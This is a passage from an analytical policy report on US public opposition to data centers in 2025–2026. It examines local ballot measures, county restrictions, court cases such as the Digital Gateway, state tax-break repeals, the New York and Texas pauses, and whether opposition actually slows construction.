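|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium (a temporary halt on new projects) | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
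| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large projects, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

Harwood was the only exception. Ohio accounts for 21 of the 41 measures, including four on a single ballot in Wilmington, so the results are better evidence about Ohio than about the country.

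The restrictive side won all 42 measures counted in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026), with between 60 and 88 percent of the vote and a median of 77 percent. Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, probably left out Harwood's measure because it covered all large industrial projects and he included only questions specifically about data centers. Of the 38 places he could match to presidential results, 29 had voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The restrictive side won about 80 percent in Trenton, Ohio, which Trump carried easily, and 82 percent in Granville, Ohio, which Kamala Harris carried.

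Only a few measures addressed the terms of a deal. Perry, Ohio, will require hyperscale developers that seek certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Grove City, Ohio, set enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community. It will also hold a public vote on any project that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. By contrast, 17 of the 27 measures that passed were full or partial bans, which leave a developer little or no room to make a better offer. But voters could only accept or reject the measure on their ballot, and some who chose a ban might have accepted a strong guarantee.

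### Who votes and who speaks

A measure usually reaches the ballot because opponents have organized, and many attempts fail. An April 2026 version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several that failed. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that petitioners were challenging, so there was nothing left to vote on.

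Towns where nobody minds a data center are unlikely to hold a vote, so the result of 40 out of 41 votes favoring limits probably overstates how often a typical town would choose them. The margins seem less distorted, since the median vote for limits was 77 percent and national polls from 2026 found that 62 to 81 percent of people who took a side opposed a local data center.

A ballot measure can also change who votes. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, more than 87 percent of voters voted no on a question about large-scale data center development, and many told NBC26 that the question was their main reason for voting (*Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*).

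Speakers at public hearings are an even more self-selected group, because they have to give up an evening. *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) examined nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings and found 1,707 that discussed data centers. It used a language model to classify each passage by topic, speaker and tone. Positive remarks led negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative remarks led by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking.

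The model agreed with the researchers' coding of tone only 76 percent of the time, but it rarely confused positive remarks with negative ones. If every remark took a side, a 60-point gap would mean that 80 percent were negative and 20 percent positive, close to the typical ballot result. Officials who dismiss the critics at a hostile hearing as a loud minority may therefore be misjudging their voters, at least in places where the issue is already contentious.

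Jobs and economic development came up in 20 to 30 percent of the discussions Rauh and colleagues studied, and the tone was more positive than for any other topic. Residents who spoke at these meetings were cautiously optimistic about growth but more worried about the costs, so officials usually hear stronger objections alongside the benefits.

### The Digital Gateway

Prince William County, Virginia, was already taxing many data centers, so it had better evidence for the promised revenue than almost anywhere else. In December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing, its supervisors rezoned land near Manassas National Battlefield Park for the Digital Gateway, a project of 37 data centers. WTOP's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026) describes over 22 million square feet of data centers on more than 2,100 acres, which would have been the largest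 data center corridor in the world. At JLARC's staffing ratio, the project would have needed about 4,400 workers.

A group of homeowners and the American Battlefield Trust sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezonings because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. Andrews (2026) reports in *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* that the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld that ruling on March 31, 2026. Two weeks later, after the county had spent $1.72 million on the case, all eight supervisors voted to stop defending the project, according to the Washington Times (2026). One developer, Compass, then dropped its appeal. The other, QTS, later terminated the project, according to WTOP's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*.

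The case was decided on an error in public notice, not on whether the revenue would arrive. A county can correct such an error by advertising a new hearing and voting again, so the supervisors probably gave up for political reasons. The American Battlefield Trust says a lame-duck board rushed the rezonings through in 2023. By 2026, the share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a new data center nearby had fallen by about half. Prince William could also afford to refuse, because it would keep the revenue from the data centers it already had.

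### Harwood

Harwood, a town of about 900 people near Fargo, North Dakota, had much less information about its proposed data center. Applied Digital, the developer of the Boyce campus in Louisiana, promised 200 to 300 jobs and new tax revenue from the $3 billion project. According to Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026), the mayor signed a non-disclosure agreement in July 2025. The company announced the project in August, and the council gave its first approval on September 2. North Dakota Monitor's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025) reported that the final vote was expected in October, but the council approved the rezoning at a special meeting on September 10. Beach (2025) reported that opponents pressed signs against the windows of the packed city hall.

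Fargo was trying to annex the site, and Mayor Blake Hankey's main argument was that if it succeeded, Harwood would have the noise and traffic without the tax benefits. One resident told the North Dakota Monitor she had come around to the project partly because of Fargo's plans. Applied Digital's chief executive told residents that it was "not an overwhelming number of jobs".

Some residents then formed a group, Voices of Harwood, and put the November measure on the ballot. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large project. Voters rejected it 325 to 105.

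That result was not an endorsement of Applied Digital's promises. Greenwood notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026) that the measure would not have affected the existing project. Hankey argued that the review process would be too expensive for such a small city and could affect other businesses, and voters who disliked the data center could still have agreed with him. According to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026), the group's supporters also blame the result on mailers partly funded by the regional chamber of commerce and on a rewritten ballot summary that they say made the measure sound more burdensome.

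Officials elsewhere have given other reasons for supporting data centers. The mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, worried about what would happen to the roads and his old high school without development, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). According to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), a commissioner in Box Elder County, Utah, argued that owners have a right to use their property as they wish, a reason that doesn't depend on jobs or revenue.

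Officials who approve a project can lose their seats. Despite the promised community payments, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council after it approved the $6 billion deal. Officials who refuse a project face a different risk, similar to Hankey's worry about Fargo. IPM Newsroom's *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate* (2026) quotes Kate Stoll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who worked with county commissioners trying to slow a project down. The developer signed a deal with the county next door, and the commissioners "got the externalities without the benefits".

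### 603 restrictions in 445 counties

Miklian combined four public sources into an inventory of 2,191 data center projects and matched it to a separate inventory of local restrictions. Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 counties adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions, 534 of them in 2026.

| Project history when a county's first restriction passed | Counties | Share |
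|---|---|---|
| No project on record at any time | 256 | 57.5% |
| A project already announced | 147 | 33.0% |
| Order of events unclear | 33 | 7.4% |
| Projects announced only afterward | 9 | 2.0% |

About 27 percent of counties with a recorded project have adopted a restriction, compared with 10 percent of counties without a recorded project. Most counties with restrictions still had no recorded project, because there are far more counties without projects than with them.

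Miklian also found that 54 counties adopted their first restriction within about two years of the first recorded announcement, 33 of them in the first six months. This count could overstate how early counties act, because developers announced many projects so recently that only the first few months are observable. Miklian therefore calculated a monthly rate that counts each county only for the months he could observe, and compared counties in the same calendar month so that the surge in 2026 would not distort the result.

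In an ordinary month, about one county in 1,000 adopts its first restriction. In the six months beginning with a project announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher than in counties with no announcement yet. Over six months, that would be about ten more restrictions per 100 counties. The increase fell to 0.38 points in the following six months, too small to distinguish from zero, and was 0.49 points after a year. So opponents seem most likely to win a restriction soon after they learn of a project, and a developer that keeps its plans secret until late in the process gives them less time to stop it.

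Restrictions also seem to spread between counties. Miklian studied neighboring counties where the same opposition group was active. In the three months after one county adopted a restriction, the other adopted its own in 5 of 54 monthly observations, compared with about 1 in 900 overall. A group that has won a moratorium in one county can take the same ordinance to the next. Officials may also expect a developer blocked in a neighboring county to come to theirs. During the debate on a one-year moratorium in Champaign County, Illinois, a board member worried that neighboring counties could put a data center on the border.

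### What the comparisons cannot prove

The evidence of spread depends on those five cases. Miklian estimated an increase of 5.8 percentage points after accounting for differences between states and months, the county's own projects and other neighbors' restrictions, but the plausible range ran from a 1.2-point decrease to a 12.7-point increase. He calls the test inconclusive, although his abstract describes a strong effect. The records of opposition groups are also weak. In a check of 100 records by language models, excerpts from the sources fully supported the named group in only seven and partly supported it in ten.

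It is also unclear whether restrictions stop projects. Builders had started on 16 percent of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, compared with 47 percent of other projects. But developers had announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, which left little time to break ground. After Miklian adjusted for the month of announcement and project size, the gap shrank to 8 percentage points, with a plausible range that included no difference.

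He found that restrictions mattered less where residents had organized first, the opposite of what he expected. In counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, builders had started on 17 of 71 projects, compared with one of 39 in counties without it. One possible reason is that a permit application gives residents something to organize against but also protects the project from later rules. In Birmingham, Alabama, for example, people fighting two projects already in permitting won a 180-day pause on applications for large data centers in March 2026, but the city let those two projects continue under the old rules.

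Miklian also matched projects and restrictions by county, although a city's ordinance applies only within the city. The restriction in Independence exempts a data center that he counts as restricted. Ten of the 24 canceled projects in the restricted group were canceled before the restriction passed, so it can't have been the reason. Weak financing or a lack of power could also stop a project, with or without a restriction. The inventory is better evidence of how common restrictions have become than of their effects.

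### Whether disappointment causes the opposition

One explanation for these votes and restrictions is that people believed earlier promises, saw few jobs and turned against the industry. Yue and Zeng's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* provides some support, reporting that opposition is more common where data centers already operate. It also reports negligible job gains in rural counties, which makes disappointment plausible.

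But counties with existing data centers could see more opposition simply because they attract more proposals. Suppose residents everywhere fight one in four proposals, whatever their past experience. A county with cheap power and several data centers attracts four new proposals, while another county attracts one. The chance of at least one fight is 68 percent in the first county and 25 percent in the second, even though their residents are equally hostile. Yue and Zeng caution that the pattern doesn't show how much opposition comes from local experience and how much from anxiety about AI.

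Disappointment over jobs explains the timing of restrictions less well. The rate of restrictions is highest in the first six months after a data center is announced, but nobody can count its permanent workers until it opens, at least a year after construction starts. If broken promises were the main cause, restrictions should become more common a few years after the announcement. Some of these counties may have had older data centers that Miklian's sources missed, but probably not enough to explain the whole pattern.

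The 256 counties with no recorded project are further evidence against local disappointment as the reason for restrictions. Their residents may still have heard about broken promises elsewhere, and a council that has read about Foxconn could reasonably restrict data centers before one arrives because it distrusts such promises.

Residents can also turn against data centers that deliver the promised revenue, because of noise, power lines and the loss of open land. Loudoun County, Virginia, received the revenue, but its governing board is divided. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) reports that Juli Briskman, a Democratic supervisor who has led efforts to slow development, is running against the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, a fellow Democrat who defends data centers for the taxes they pay.

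General dislike of AI explains some things that disappointment can't, including the restrictions in counties with no project and the similar results in Republican and Democratic towns. *The American people really hate data centers* notes that data centers are now less popular than coal plants, which do far more harm to their neighbors' health, and concludes that people mostly object for reasons other than physical effects. The comparison is some evidence for this, but people may know little about the health effects of either, and a coal plant employs more people for the power and land it uses.

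Dislike of AI also can't explain where and when governments act. People dislike AI all over the country, but governments are most likely to impose restrictions just after a developer names a site. Texas and Michigan residents have similar views on a statewide ban, yet Caltech counts bans in one Texas county and 12 Michigan counties. Much of that gap probably exists because Texas counties have little authority over land use. Widespread suspicion of AI and technology companies may make people ready to object, while a nearby proposal prompts them to act and local law determines whether they can.

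To test directly whether disappointment over jobs increases opposition, researchers could compare opposition to the next proposal in counties where companies met their job targets and counties where they missed them. They would need job counts that some states, such as Washington, keep secret.

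## State tax breaks and the pace of construction

Falling public support has so far affected where and on what terms companies build data centers more than how much they build. In 2026, bills to cut state tax breaks failed in more states than they passed in. New York and Texas paused approvals for large projects. Those pauses could slow construction more than a tax increase would, because a company can pay a higher tax but can't run servers without power.

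### Which states cut their tax breaks

Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict data center subsidies in 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). The bills passed in eight states and failed in 17. Only Maine repealed all of its subsidies, while Alabama tightened the time limits on its subsidies and Oregon paused its subsidies pending a study. *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports that Arizona's budget freezes the state's sales tax exemption through 2029.

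Without action by their legislatures, the governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their tax break programs, and Nebraska's governor excluded data centers from the state's main business incentives. These steps are easier to reverse than laws. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, had already changed sides once, since in 2025 he vetoed an attempt to end the exemption for building materials (Donaldson, 2025, *Following DeWine's veto, sales tax break for Ohio data centers survives*).

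Pennsylvania still has its tax exemption for data centers, though it is sometimes mistakenly listed among the states that have repealed theirs. Corbley (2026), in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*, wrote that the legislature passed a repeal in late June. The mistake is understandable because 197 of 202 House members and 44 of 50 senators voted for bills that would have ended the exemption, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. state lawmakers found common ground on this data center policy* (2026). State Senator Katie Muth told the newspaper that many colleagues had voted for repeal for "show, so everybody can send out mailers". The two chambers never agreed on a bill to send to the governor, and the final budget only requires data centers above 10 megawatts to disclose their energy and water use, according to *Lawmakers up transparency for data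 centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched* (Huangpu, 2026).

Governor Josh Shapiro issued an executive order in August. It requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local consent before they receive state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The order is not a moratorium, and Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) reports that developers can still get around it.

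Virginia, the largest market, kept its exemption. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's new tax on data centers' electricity was a compromise with state senators who wanted to repeal the exemption. Andrews (2026) reports in *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax* that the rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $9.6 million. The tax is capped at $600 million a year for the whole industry, while the value of the exemption grows with every purchase of servers.

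### Pauses in New York and Texas

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. It halts new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that it will last up to a year.

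The size of the effect is hard to judge. Large projects seeking grid connections in New York, including data centers, would use more than 12 gigawatts, but Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted investment at $10 billion. Meta first planned to spend that much on one Louisiana campus, so most of the 12 gigawatts would probably go to other kinds of projects or to data centers without firm plans.

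Texas has paused approvals of grid connections for data centers, rather than building permits. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) notes that the directive sets no completion date and leaves unclear whether a project can proceed once it passes its own audit. ERCOT postponed a review of large projects already in its queue. Developers must also disclose their water use, owners and tax breaks.

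Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" less than a year earlier, when Google announced a $40 billion investment there, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature protects residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is in Texas.

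Hinojosa's demands suggest she wants to change the terms of construction more than to end it. She wants companies to hire licensed union workers and stop using non-disclosure agreements. Her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* asked for a halt only until the legislature could act, and the next session begins in January 2027. If a moratorium delayed every Texas project by six months and none moved elsewhere, the national buildout would be delayed by about six weeks on average. The delay would be much longer if lawmakers could not agree on new rules.

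Her record is also less hostile to the industry than her campaign was. In 2023 she voted to extend the state's sales tax exemption to campuses on separate parcels of land, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The bill died in the state Senate.

James Talarico, the incoming US senator from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, though only the state legislature can do that. San Antonio Current reported that Clayton Tucker, the incoming Texas agriculture commissioner, campaigned on helping communities fight projects and called for a special session. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine also support pauses on data center construction. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in 2026, but the outgoing governor vetoed it, so a second attempt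 would have a better chance.

These candidates campaigned on many issues, so their victories don't show that voters wanted a halt above all else. Most of them have not yet taken office. Washington State's governor is already in office, but his plan to end the remaining tax breaks needs the legislature's approval. The plan would raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson.

### Why ending a subsidy need not stop construction

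Bahar and Wright estimate, in work published by Brookings, that incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in hyperscale counties and 62 percent in colocation counties. For a $10 billion hyperscale campus, 2 percent is $200 million. If the owner had to wait a year to connect the finished campus to the grid, and its cost of capital was 8 percent a year, the delay would cost $800 million, not counting lost business. A company in that position would be better off choosing a site with power over one with the tax break.

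The 2 percent may be too low, because many states don't publish what their exemptions cost. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that losing an exemption could raise a project's cost by 7 percent or more. That is close to a typical combined state and local sales tax rate, so it is plausible where nearly all of a project's cost is taxable equipment. At 7 percent, the same $10 billion campus would cost $700 million more, which is still less than the cost of a year without power in the example.

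A sales tax exemption alone couldn't save a company 62 percent of its taxable purchases, because no American sales tax rate comes close to that. The 62 percent figure may be the ratio of tax breaks on tenants' servers to the cost of the owner's building, or it may reflect large local abatements. Either way, repeal should hurt colocation owners more, since their tenants can often lease space in another state.

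Business groups argue that companies would leave if states repealed the tax breaks. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry told lawmakers that repeal "threatens to place Pennsylvania at a competitive disadvantage" and would change the rules after companies had invested. Technology companies did expand in Oregon when Washington's exemption lapsed, and Meta told Louisiana it would not build there without an exemption.

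Both sides can be right because one is counting projects in a single state and the other is counting them nationwide. Suppose Georgia has ten planned data centers and ends its exemption. An estimated 30 percent of projects would not locate in Georgia without the exemption, so three would move to other states and seven would stay and pay the tax. The country would still get ten. If every state ended its exemption, the three would have no tax reason to leave Georgia, though higher costs might still cancel a few marginal projects. But about 40 states offer some subsidy, and the first to stop risks losing projects to the others.

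### What "blocked or delayed" means

Several organizations track projects that face local opposition, but their totals measure different things. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells detailed reports on political risk. Fortune (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give its totals for the next two quarters. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) summarizes a count of cancellations by Heatmap Pro, a data service from the news outlet Heatmap. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), from the consultancy Carbon Direct, combines canceled, stalled and withdrawn projects. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports the newest count, which comes from Relae.

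| Compiler | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Carbon Direct | 2025 and early 2026 | Canceled, stalled or withdrawn | 46 | Over $170 billion |
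| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Adding these rows would count some projects more than once. The totals also go out of date quickly. In August, McGuireWoods put blocked or delayed investment at $64 billion, less than half of what Data Center Watch had counted in the first quarter alone. That figure matches Relae's only by coincidence, since the quarter Relae covered had not ended by then.

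Of Relae's 16 cancellations, seven followed formal denials, four followed zoning bans, and five were withdrawn by developers. Cancellations are stronger evidence of lost projects than delays are, but a developer can still take a rejected plan to another county. The developer may also have proposed the same project in several places while intending to build only one.

Local decisions to delay or reject data centers do not always last. In Hill County, Texas, commissioners approved a one-year moratorium in May after hours of negative testimony, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). They later replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers, The Texas Tribune reported. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after the town voted against it, according to Fortune.

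Suppose opponents disrupt ten one-gigawatt projects, and developers abandon two, move three to other counties and finish five a year late. Journalists could accurately report that 10 gigawatts were blocked or delayed, but all except two gigawatts would eventually be built.

### Opposition compared with construction and power

The 4.7 gigawatts of data center projects that developers canceled in 2025 equal about 2 percent of the American pipeline, or 6 percent of the part in active development. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the pipeline at 241 gigawatts, with a third in active development, according to CIO Dive.

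The 16 canceled projects in Relae's more recent count would have used about three gigawatts if they were the same average size as Heatmap Pro's. The real estate firm JLL reports that tenants took up a record 25 gigawatts in North America in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center World. That averages 12.5 gigawatts every three months, and the canceled projects equal nearly a quarter of that amount. But many of the canceled proposals were at an early stage and might have failed anyway, while the capacity that tenants took up already had customers.

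JLL's figure probably includes space that tenants reserved before it was built. Latitude Media (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline Climate counted only 16 gigawatts due to open worldwide in 2026, with five under construction early in the year. Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that as many as 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months.

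In 2025, 26 percent of data center projects missed their opening year, and Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 projects to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power shortages, scarce grid equipment and opposition among the causes. An industry source quoted by CIO Dive called power and electrical equipment "the main driver of construction delays". A project that faces local opposition might therefore have been late without it.

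Where power supply limits construction more than local approval does, the number of data centers built falls by less than the number rejected. If a region has enough electricity for ten data centers, developers want to build 30, and councils reject ten, the other 20 still compete for ten connections and ten still get built. Rejections reduce the total only when the rejected sites have power and no other project is ready to replace them.

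*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) similarly concludes that grid connections limit the large operators more than local approval does, and that opposition mostly hurts smaller companies looking for new sites. Clark and Halsey wrote in February, before Abbott made developers in the Texas grid queue get political approval to receive power. The two limits are no longer separate there.

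### Ways around a refusal

A company's simplest option is to build where it is already welcome. Clark and Halsey say large operators prefer expanding their existing campuses to finding new sites, which avoids another approval fight but puts more demand on the same grid and neighbors. A remote site may have fewer objectors but need a new transmission line. The Navy has also invited companies to put data centers on its bases, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. That could turn a local dispute into a national one, because residents would blame the federal government for overriding them.

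States can also take the decision away from local governments. Texas already comes close, because its counties have little power over land use. The Texas Tribune counted at least 248 planned data centers in the state, nearly half of them in unincorporated areas where only the county governs. Goochland County, Virginia, chose a similar arrangement by creating a technology zone where approval is settled in advance. Developers face few local obstacles under both arrangements, but state politicians become responsible for unpopular projects when the state overrides local governments. Governor Abbott responded to that pressure by pausing approvals across the ERCOT grid at once, which no county could have done. Pennsylvania's order instead makes local consent a condition of state permits.

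Clark and Halsey report that some operators and landowners are suing local governments that reject their projects. A lawsuit can win approval for one site, but it takes time and confirms residents' suspicion that the company will not accept a refusal.

A data center with its own gas turbines can open without waiting for the grid, and it may avoid a pause that applies to grid connections, as in Texas. It would still be subject to a limit like New York's, which depends on how much electricity a project needs. The developer must pay for the generators, fuel and backup that a utility would otherwise provide. Neighbors worried about their electricity bills may be relieved, but the turbines would expose them to exhaust and more noise. TechSpot reports that gas plants can attract additional opposition.

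Building abroad works mainly for computing that doesn't need to be near American customers, such as training AI models. Companies would still need power, and Data Center Watch now tracks opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa over many of the same issues. An American company may also be less welcome abroad than at home, as the German survey experiment found. It would also depend on another government's rules, and American officials who want AI infrastructure at home could object.

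### Signs that support is recovering or failing

A drop in blocked projects would not be enough to show that public acceptance had recovered. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, while polls that repeated their questions found opposition rising. Developers may have stopped proposing projects in hostile places. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, reports that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before anyone proposes a data center, and a count of cancellations leaves out projects that were never proposed. A better measure would be the share of sites with secured power that fail for lack of local consent.

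If New York lets its temporary moratorium end in 2027 and sets rules that developers can meet, construction there can resume at a higher cost. Repeated extensions, or new moratoria in Texas and Georgia, would close off large markets that companies can't easily replace.

The strongest warning of a slowdown would be states applying new rules to projects already under way. Oldham County, Kentucky, did this on a small scale when it dropped a planned exception for applications already on file. The developer of a 100-megawatt project then abandoned it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). The law firm advises developers to consider how lenders view the risk of a halt. If lenders charged more for that risk everywhere, opposition in a few states would raise construction costs nationwide.

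Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, must now approve special tax financing for any future project whose costs or tax base exceed $10 million. These votes could test directly whether public support for data centers recovers. A majority vote for the financing would show more reliably than a poll that residents thought the deal was worth it.
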